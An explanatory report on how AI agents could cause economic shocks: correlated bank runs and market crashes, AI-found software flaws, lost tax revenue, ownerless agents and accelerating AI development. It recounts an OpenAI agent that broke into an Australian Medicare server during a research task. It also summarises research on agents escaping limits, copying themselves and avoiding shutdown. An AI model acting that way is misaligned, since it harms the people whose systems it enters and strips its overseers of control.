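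Nobody in this example fears that the bank will fail. Deposit insurance, which guarantees savings up to a limit, gives people less reason to panic, but it does not stop an agent from moving insured money to a slightly better account. The Bank of England's November record says that even agents that act as intended could make deposits move faster if they respond in the same way to information or incentives. That would leave banks and authorities less time to react. The record also says that some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

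The kind of AI could also matter. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested AI investors in a simplified investment fund. Each investor could withdraw early or stay, and staying became less attractive as more others withdrew. When the fund's investment had some risk of failing, simple programs that learned by trial and error too often withdrew when staying was the better choice on average. They had learned to avoid staying after a few bad experiences.

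Language models did not make this mistake, because they worked out the average outcome. They had difficulty when the best choice depended on what everyone else would do. Given identical instructions, they made different guesses about the others, so some withdrew and some stayed. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that agents with the same model and instructions will always act alike. But the variation also makes the size of a run hard to predict. Anand and colleagues expect their findings to apply to bank runs too, although they did not simulate a bank.

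### How much do autonomous agents trade today?

Agents have little independent power over markets so far. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on June 30, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November the Bank still judged the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

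Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Of the financial firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Fewer firms allowed more autonomy, with 22% giving agents conditional autonomy and 2% giving them broad autonomy.

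Ordinary investors may be adopting trading agents faster than banks are. Wang and Saxena cite a figure of more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts at Robinhood, an American broker, by September 2026. Agents are therefore already trading for the public, where banks' risk managers have no say, though the number of accounts does not show how much money they control.

Today's agents are also slow. Wang and Saxena timed the most widely used academic design at more than four minutes per decision, while high-speed trading firms act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An agent this slow can't take part in a crash that lasts a few seconds, but it can add to one that lasts half an hour and place orders based on prices four minutes old.

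### Would existing circuit breakers stop a crash?

Exchanges already have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically after a large price move. In the United States, all share trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share if its price stays too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the limit is usually 5%.

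These rules give people time to find out what has happened, and they work whether the sellers are people or machines. But a fall that agents cause may not trigger them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the single-share pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a false news report.

The simulation's settings may explain this. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares over one four-minute cycle, together they sell 500 shares a second. The simulated buyers take 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so buying and selling balance at about $94. By the time the price falls that far, its average over the past five minutes has fallen too, so the price may never be 5% below that average.

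Controls closer to the agents worked better. When Wang and Saxena added a mechanism that froze orders without waiting for the model, and hard loss limits enforced by ordinary software, the agents no longer caused or deepened crashes. However, *Agentic Trading* warns that if many agents have stop-losses, which are instructions to sell once losses reach a set level, they could all sell at the same moment.

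In June, Breeden asked whether markets might need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested this as a subject for research and did not propose a rule. The research includes *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They are building a simulated market to learn what makes AI portfolio managers reach the same decisions.

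A circuit breaker that stopped only agents would depend on knowing which orders came from them. The Bank of England has called for similar identification of consumer agents, with a record of which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Any breaker can also make selling worse if traders expect it. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they halted trading on two days and investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Agents that plan ahead could also learn to sell before an expected halt.

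### Could varied agents steady the market?

A market is steadier when some participants want to buy what others want to sell. Agents could take opposite sides of a trade if their owners had different aims, even if the agents ran on the same model. For example, a pension fund's agent that invests for 30 years could buy shares that a day trader's agent has to sell by evening.

Using models from different companies should help too, but in theory only up to a point. Ross and colleagues divide each agent's behaviour into a part it shares with agents on the same family of models, a part it shares with all agents, and a part of its own. In an illustrative case, these make up 30%, 10% and 60% of the variance. If 1,000 agents all use one family, the correlation between any two is 0.4, and the standard deviation of their total orders is about 633 times that of a single agent's. If they divide equally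 among ten families, the multiple falls to about 361. Even if no two agents used the same family, it would be about 318, because they would all read the same news and face the same market.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that if agents copy one another more under stress, they will move together even when they run on different models. Different sources of information and different rules about whom to trust might prevent this.

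Each firm wants the best model it can get, and may lose clients if it picks a worse one for the sake of variety in the market. Ross and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, which firms may be unable to solve without some form of coordination.

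## How could AI-driven cyberattacks become a shared economic shock?

Firms that run the same software can fail together, as can agents that run on the same model. A flaw in a widely used program may let an attacker into every company that runs it, and those companies stay exposed until someone writes a patch and they install it. Most cyberattacks hit one victim and don't affect the wider economy. An attack becomes an economic shock when it stops thousands of firms in the same week, or stops one service that thousands of firms need, such as a payment system.

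AI raises the risk by reducing the skilled labour an attack requires. When a break-in takes an expert several weeks, criminals concentrate on victims who can pay a large ransom. If an agent can do the same work in an hour, a dental practice or a small parts supplier becomes worth attacking too. Attacks may also occur without a criminal, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### Flaws arrive faster than repairs

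Daly (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Surge Forces PHP Outages, Business Delays*, cites an estimate by Arpit Jain, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the main public catalogue of software flaws will issue 100,000 notices in 2026 alone. It has issued about 350,000 since 1999. The US agency that analyses these flaws has stopped trying to examine every one and now prioritises the riskiest. In October the software company Oracle issued a single update that covered 1,209 flaws, 95 of them critical.

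Engineers can fix a software flaw once researchers report it, so a longer catalogue of known flaws is dangerous only to the extent that they remain unpatched. The number of unpatched flaws is roughly the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time to patch. At 100,000 flaws a year and 30 days each, about 8,200 are unpatched on any given day. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, firms would have to cut the average patch time to 15 days to keep the number at 8,200. No firm runs all of that software and many of the flaws are minor, but the same arithmetic applies to the flaws in the software each firm uses.

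Patching software flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Companies test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something else, and often have to take a system offline to install it. Much of the software they rely on is also free, and its maintainers have little money. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains a programming language behind most of the world's websites, receives more and more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before.

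Insurance spreads the cost of attacks only when they are unconnected. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 firms $20,000 a year each, for a total of $200 million. In an ordinary year, 100 firms claim $1 million each, and the insurer can easily pay. If one flaw in shared software let attackers into 500 of those firms in a week, the insurer would owe $500 million. Firms that had counted on the insurance money might have to borrow, cancel orders or close.

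### What would happen if Fedwire stopped?

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). On an average working day, it moved about $4.6 trillion in 886,695 transfers, which averaged more than $5 million each. At this rate, Fedwire moves the equivalent of annual US output roughly every seven working days, because banks send the same dollars back and forth many times.

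Other systems could carry only part of this traffic. CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments, handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025*. Taking on all of Fedwire's payments would more than triple its usual volume. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, averaged about $3 billion a day in the second quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of Fedwire's average.

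These averages describe normal traffic, and each system could probably carry more in an emergency. But Mueller reports that the private alternatives do not have the capacity for all transactions. Payments Dive reports that the Federal Reserve said it would raise the limit on a single FedNow payment from $1 million to $10 million, but banks would still have to split anything larger. CHIPS also relies partly on Fedwire, which its members use to fund the network each morning, so CHIPS would be more useful if Fedwire failed in the afternoon than if it stayed down for a week.

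Banks would therefore have to choose which payments to send first. They could prioritize those that other firms urgently need, such as money for payroll, and delay transfers between two accounts of the same company.

### Delayed payments and lost money

Stopping a payment delays it but doesn't destroy the money. If Fedwire fails an hour before a carmaker pays a supplier $5 million, the carmaker still has the money and still owes it. If the payment arrives a day late, the supplier loses about $550 in interest at 4% a year, and the carmaker gains the same amount. Delaying a whole day's Fedwire payments by a day would shift only about $500 million in interest from recipients to payers.

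The harm arises because people had already promised the money to others. The supplier may have to repay a $5 million loan that afternoon, and its lender may have promised the same $5 million to someone else. All of them can miss their payments even if they are solvent, meaning they own more than they owe.

To contain a delay, authorities can keep payment systems open into the evening, ask lenders to wait and lend to banks that run short. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to collect money that other firms owed it. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank survived. Such a loan would help less if Fedwire itself stopped, because a bank could not easily pass the money on.

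Damage to the records of who owns what would be much worse. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes a worst-case scenario from Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of serious dangers to the country. Attackers overwrite the data on financial companies' hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. Customers who doubt their account balances might then withdraw whatever they could, which could threaten the whole financial system. Deposit insurance would be slow to calm them, because the insurer has to know how much each customer had. The scenario is meant for planning and does not show that such an attack is likely.

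A failure of American payment systems would also hurt countries that played no part in causing it. When a Chinese manufacturer sells machinery to a Brazilian buyer in dollars, the money usually moves between accounts at banks in the United States. A long outage would delay such sales as well as China's trade with the United States.

### Warnings from banks and regulators

Mueller, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that banks warned the US government in early 2026 that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including Federal Reserve payment systems such as Fedwire. In April, treasury secretary Bessent met Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the chief executives of systemically important banks. They discussed the risks posed by Mythos, an Anthropic model adept at finding software flaws.

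The bankers had worried about payment outages long before Mythos, and had spent years working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on other ways to transfer money. Mueller's report gives no indication that anyone had used the model against Fedwire, but its abilities made an old problem more urgent. Bessent later steered the administration away from a hands-off approach to AI.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, gave a similar warning to the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In a letter published on August 31, 2026, he told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes him as adding that this could undermine confidence across markets, especially because financial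 firms depend on a few outside suppliers.

The FSB's summary of the letter calls the effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". The phrase comes just after a description of what frontier models can do, so it more likely means the most immediate danger from those models than, as Martin reads it, the most immediate concern for the whole financial system. The summary gives at least as much attention to fragile government debt markets and investors' growing use of borrowed money. These problems could combine, since an attack that frightened investors could set off margin calls at funds that had borrowed heavily.

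Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once, or at a shared supplier. He also wanted them to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He asked governments to take steps to make the release of advanced models safer. A bank that improves its own backups still has no say over which models a laboratory in another country releases.

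### How NotPetya returned to Russia

In 2017 Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms* (Fei, 2026) describes how it disrupted Ukrainian government agencies and infrastructure, then spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies that operated there. It reached at least 2,000 organisations in over 60 countries, including Russia, and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

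NotPetya used no AI, so it is evidence of how damage spreads but not of what AI adds. The worm spread through the networks connecting companies' offices, which cross borders because companies trade internationally. Any government that attacks through widely used software risks harming its own firms in the same way. But the damage in Russia did not stop its government from attacking Ukrainian networks in later years. A government may accept some harm to its own economy if its enemy suffers more.

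The $10 billion cost was also small compared with the world economy, at about 0.01% of global output in 2017. It was a tenth of the loss that Saeri and colleagues used as one threshold for catastrophe. One of the most destructive cyberattacks in history therefore came nowhere near causing a global recession. An attack would probably have to last much longer, spread much further or stop something as central as Fedwire to cause one.

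Another worm, WannaCry, hurt both major powers in the same year. It affected about 18,000 internet addresses in China, where it disrupted universities and energy systems, and caused serious problems at two large American hospital groups. The US government blamed North Korea. Neither the United States nor China could prevent such attacks by others simply by restraining its own forces. Fei fears that AI will let criminals and terrorists mount attacks on a scale that once required a state, and wants the two countries to agree on limits for AI-driven worms.

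### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more recent scare began with PHP, which runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language is known (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). Whittaker explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to show that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026).

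Calif alerted the PHP Foundation, which spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get the patches early. The public release followed on October 21. Governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

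These shutdowns cost money even when no attacker got in. Jain told Daly that when a company switches off an important system, it may be unable to send invoices or match incoming payments to customers' accounts. Its own payments may go out late, and it may need a short-term loan even though its business is sound. Insurance generally does not cover a shutdown for a routine patch, but some policies may pay if the company can document an imminent threat.

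Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Thomas Caspers of Germany's cyber agency told reporters that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than his agency had expected.

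As of October 26, the only well-documented successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

A small number of real break-ins followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that the US cyber agency CISA confirmed attackers were using both flaws and gave federal agencies until October 29 to install the patches. That day, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, alleged that a suspected Chinese group had used the flaws to break into servers affiliated with the US government. If Dream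 is right, the same flaws that endangered companies in both countries also gave one of them a way to spy on the other, which gives governments a reason to keep some flaws secret instead of reporting them.

Whittaker concluded at the end of October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass attacks, although many servers still lacked the patch. On November 23, Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) that a related flaw had reopened the attack path. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) appeared in early December under a headline that left open whether October had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

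### Does AI help defenders more?

The PHP case gives defenders some reason for optimism. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Defenders could then prepare repairs in private and protect the biggest hosts first. If they can do this repeatedly, old software will gradually become safer. Bailey's letter also says frontier AI offers "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense". Martin reported in September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, and that widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws had not followed.

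But the defenders' lead in October was short. Amazon detected attackers probing for the flaws four days before the public announcement. Whittaker thinks they had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Once the patch was public, one security researcher's team built a working attack in less than a day. Many small organisations take far longer to install an update. If the large hosts protected 95% of ten million websites on the first day, 500,000 would still be vulnerable on the second.

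Defenders were also lucky that the two flaws were unusually difficult to exploit. If they had been easier, many more attackers might have succeeded in the first few hours, before most small sites had patched. One such episode is not enough to determine whether AI favours attack or defence in general.

The benefit also depends on a firm's size. A large bank can pay for AI that searches its software for flaws and for engineers who fix them. A small supplier may have neither, even though attackers can use the same models against it. AI could therefore make break-ins less likely at the largest institutions and more common at smaller firms. That would be better for financial stability than the reverse, unless the large institutions depend on a weakly defended firm.

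Good backups help whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first. If a bank can rebuild its records within a day from a copy attackers cannot reach, an attack meant to destroy account balances will only delay payments.

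## Could agents weaken a government's hold on its economy?

Agents could weaken a government's control of its economy slowly, without a crash or a cyberattack. They could undermine what the state needs to keep control: tax revenue, someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, and officials who know enough to overrule the systems they use.

### Fewer wages to tax

The US federal government gets about half its revenue from individual income tax and roughly a third from payroll taxes on wages. If agents replaced paid workers quickly, this revenue would fall just as more people needed support.

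A country with 100 million workers who each earn $60,000 and pay a quarter of it in tax would collect $1.5 trillion a year from taxes on work. Suppose agents then replaced 5 million of these workers, who found no other job and each received $20,000 a year in support. The government would lose $75 billion a year in tax and pay out $100 billion, leaving a gap of $175 billion.

The government gets some of the money back through other taxes. Employers save $300 billion in wages. If they spend $100 billion of that on agents and keep the rest as profit, a 20% profit tax raises $40 billion. To close the whole gap, the government would have to tax the extra profit at 87.5%. It could also tax the agents' supplier, but if the supplier is abroad, much of that revenue will go to another country.

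The result depends heavily on how soon people find new work. If all 5 million take new jobs that pay 20% less than their old ones, the support payments stop and the lost tax shrinks to $15 billion a year. With the $40 billion from profits, the treasury ends up $25 billion ahead.

In China, job losses would reduce tax revenue mainly because people would spend less. Personal income tax made up only about 8% of the country's tax revenue in 2024, compared with 38% for value-added tax. China's leaders still worry about employment. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, instructed officials in its AI Plus plan to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards fields that create them. The plan also sets a target of more than 70% penetration for agents and smart devices by 2027, so officials have to speed up adoption while limiting its effect on jobs.

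### How far has AI replaced workers?

Call centres are an early test, because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

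The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. But in middle-income countries, call centre jobs had followed the same trend as other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, other office jobs have kept growing while call centre jobs have stalled or declined, so a general slump cannot explain the difference.

Few of the workers who move on do better. In the middle-income countries studied, 10.8% of them moved into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is closer to the milder version of the example, in which people find work but pay less tax.

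The fall is also slow, at roughly 2% a year, and is not happening in every country. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. Its growth does not contradict the global figures, because it includes other office services as well as call centres.

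Across the US economy, the effect on jobs is hard to find. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of businesses use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged the effects on employment small and mixed, and thought the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

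Economists disagree about what the small effects mean. Feng (冯, 2026) interviewed two of them for a Chinese business news outlet in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Jason Furman, a former White House economist, saw disruption among young workers and in certain industries, but not more widely. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD was more sceptical. He thought companies that blamed AI for layoffs were using it as an excuse, and were cutting jobs because they had hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

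For now, AI is probably helping the US treasury. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", and warned that much of the growth could disappear if AI shares lost their gains. A government could therefore lose revenue if agents replace workers, or if investors decide that agents are worth less than they had hoped.

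### The breach Australia did not know about

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not find out for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The agent had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

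OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It waited until September 10 to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, and then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

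About 92 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either, and even after receiving OpenAI's description, its staff took until September 15 to confirm that the weakness existed.

OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare system may also have affected three more government systems, Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its handling of the response. The model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare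 system* (2026).

Australia lost only part of its state control. It did not know what had happened on its own server, but it could still make and enforce rules. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and local media reported that a senior OpenAI executive would fly in to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. This was possible because the agent belonged to a company that the government could identify and locate, and that had a reputation to protect.

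### Agents that nobody owns

Nobody would have written to Services Australia if the agent had had no owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which people cannot shut down and which may also hold cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues suggest that someone could build such an agent on purpose, or that an ordinary agent could escape its limits and copy itself.

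An agent with digital money could pay for its own computing. A chip rented at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year. An agent that earned more than this, for example by writing software, could keep renting the chip after its owner had died, gone bankrupt or forgotten about it. Cryptocurrency suits this purpose because anyone can open an account without giving a name, and no bank can reverse a payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire and spend resources like this are a new class of AI.

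Allen and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments to show how close such agents are. In one, models made a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In another, models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers, such as starting rented servers and writing programs that spread. They never completed the whole process, and had particular trouble proving their identity. Both experiments predate the models that attacked Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

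The survey's more frightening claims are projections. Allen and colleagues expect agents with many different goals to seek money and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. They also point to the hacking skills of models such as Mythos. An agent with all these traits and no owner would be very hard to stop, but the survey does not document one.

Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that owning a crypto wallet would put an agent beyond human control, because the agent still runs on someone's servers and the administrator can shut them down. A wallet only lets it pay without asking permission. Governments can also restrict some digital money. Circle and Tether, which issue the main stablecoins (digital tokens meant to stay worth a dollar), already freeze tokens when authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. To escape these controls, an agent would need an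 open-weight model, a host that ignored court orders and a currency that nobody could freeze.

Many of the agents now on sale may not trade on their own. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a separate IC3 study that covered more than 1,900 projects. Most platforms selling crypto tokens linked to AI agents showed no clear evidence that agents traded on their own, although the tokens were worth more than $3 billion in total. The people most at risk from these agents so far have been the token holders, who lost a combined $191.7 million.

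The law is poorly prepared for truly independent agents. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not foresee software that transacts with no human involved. American money transmission rules cover businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency, but not people who merely use it. An agent that held its own keys and dealt directly with other agents would look like a user. Regulators would then have to ask, as Allen and colleagues put it, "who is the operator?"

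Even when an agent has a known owner, the law may not hold anyone responsible for what it does. Reed and colleagues explain that a person's legal responsibility for the failure of a machine or a human representative depends on whether they could have foreseen the failure and what they did to prevent it. The owner of an agent that chooses its own methods may plausibly argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. Reed and colleagues want developers to share responsibility but would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, and an ownerless agent has no such user.

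### Losing the ability to say no

Agents that work as intended could still weaken a government that came to depend on them. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. He also asks what would happen to the people who learn by doing that work. If a government office stopped hiring 25-year-olds, the harm might not be noticeable for ten years, and by then the office might have no experienced economists who could tell when an agent's forecast was wrong.

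*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a much broader argument from this kind of dependence. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to hand over more of it, because it may otherwise fall behind its rivals. Even if no AI rebelled, people would have less power to refuse what the system produced, though they might still vote and own shares.

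The problems also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI and less from human work can use the money to press for laws that favour AI. Those laws let the companies replace more workers, who then have less income and influence to object with.

A tax office, for example, could lose leverage over its supplier if it replaced inspectors who cost $90 million a year with agents that cost $10 million. It could cancel the contract at any time, but training new inspectors would take three years, and in the meantime many people would underpay their taxes. If the supplier tripled its price or refused to add a safeguard, the office would probably give in. If the supplier were foreign, its government might also be able to use the contract as leverage.

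Faithful agents do not remove the pressure to keep up with others, though critics can reply that people would still give the orders. A minister could tell her agents to warn her if her department was becoming too dependent on them, and voters could replace her if she ignored the warnings. Even so, every ministry might prefer to keep some inspectors and still dismiss them to meet its budget, just as fishing companies can empty a lake they would all rather keep full.

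Modern governments already depend on electricity to collect taxes, yet power companies do not run the state. Governments regulate their prices, require spare capacity and can take them over if they fail. They could treat AI suppliers in much the same way, and the tax office would be in a much stronger position if it had a second supplier and a small team of human inspectors. But agents differ from power stations in that officials may ask them to help write the rules for agents.

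Experience with oil partly supports the argument. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens, perhaps because they need less tax from them. Norway, a commonly cited exception, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. A country might likewise do better if it decided how to tax and govern AI before it came to rely on the revenue.

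Slow adoption gives governments some time to do this. In July, Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to benefit substantially from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on incentives and history, not on measurements of how quickly people are losing influence, so it offers little guide to how much time remains. Governments would have less time if AI greatly sped up AI research.

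### Identity checks and separate markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to keep an economy of AI agents accountable. They thought this economy was on course to arise without a plan and connect closely to the human economy, so that a crash among agents could spread to it. They wanted people to design the agent economy deliberately instead.

As part of the design, each agent would carry a digital identifier and signed credentials, which others could check to find out who was responsible for it and what it was allowed to do. People could prove they were human, which would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of customers. Secure transaction records would help investigators trace what had happened.

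The evidence on ownerless agents gives some support to requiring identity checks at every cloud company. In tests, these checks were among the main obstacles for models that tried to copy themselves to outside computers. More capable agents might still get past them with stolen documents or by paying a person to open an account.

A credential is also only as trustworthy as the body that signs it. Allen and colleagues note that a blockchain registry can preserve what an owner claims about an agent but cannot show that the claim is true. A credential would not have kept the OpenAI agent out of the Medicare site either, because the agent got in through a flaw that required no account. At best, Services Australia could have learned whose agent it was by checking the server's records for a signature.

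The other main idea is to separate the agents' market from the wider economy. For example, agents might bid for computing time in special credits, with a rule limiting the exchange of credits for dollars to $10 million a day. If a fault made the credits worthless overnight, the agents could withdraw at most $10 million that day, giving supervisors time to step in. Tomašev and colleagues also suggested giving each person's agent the same starting budget in some auctions, so that richer people could not outbid everyone else.

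Agents that book hotels or pay suppliers have to use real money, so the more useful agents are, the less separate they can be from the real economy. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat separation as a matter of degree. Where agents do handle real money, Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and automatic suspension if its spending suddenly speeds up. They favour such limits because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done the damage.

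All these controls are weaker if only one country adopts them. An agent that American cloud companies turned away could rent a server elsewhere and still sell to American customers. A country might skip the identity checks to attract such agents, because it would earn the rent while other countries bore most of the harm.

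## What would make AI development itself uncontrollable?

AI development would become uncontrollable if new models arrived faster than people could test, understand and, if necessary, stop them. This could happen if AI did so much of the work of building better AI that each generation arrived sooner than the last. Competition could make it harder to slow down, because a company or government might fear that a rival would overtake it.

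The feedback starts with ordinary engineering. Staff at an AI company write training software, test ideas on small models and use the best ideas in a large one. Once a model can write software and run experiments, it does some of this work, and the company finishes its next model sooner. If that model is a better researcher, it does more of the work on the model after that.

Many people call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) note that some use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. The two economists work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. They prefer to ask whether the feedback is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

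### When progress speeds up and when it slows

Suppose AI capability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and so on. The time for all of them together is:

12 + 12 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.8² + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

However many doublings follow, they all happen within 60 months of the start. The tenth takes about seven weeks and the twentieth about five days. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the last, the tenth takes more than two years and the first ten take 16 years altogether.

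Limited supplies of chips and electricity would eventually stop the doubling, but development could become too fast to oversee well before then. If it takes three months to test a new model properly, testers can keep up for the first seven doublings. From the eighth, which begins after about 47 months, the next model is ready before they have finished testing the last one.

Acceleration can also be gradual. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took 0.97 times as long as the one before, all of them together would take 400 months, or about 33 years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* likewise says that the effects on a whole economy may take decades to appear when feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth.

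### What decides which case holds

How long each doubling takes compared with the last depends on how much the last one sped up research and how much harder the next one is. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next needs 1.2 times as much work, the next takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, times as long. If the next needs 1.65 times as much work, it takes 1.1 times as long, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research by the same amount. Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

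Experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a doubling takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of experiments on scarce chips. AI that did the thinking and programming ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 6.6, and even infinitely fast AI would leave the six months of experiments. A company can buy more chips or choose its experiments better, but the AI doing the research also needs chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

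*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth became infinite in the model. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The assumption that it would spread that fast is much less certain than the mathematics.

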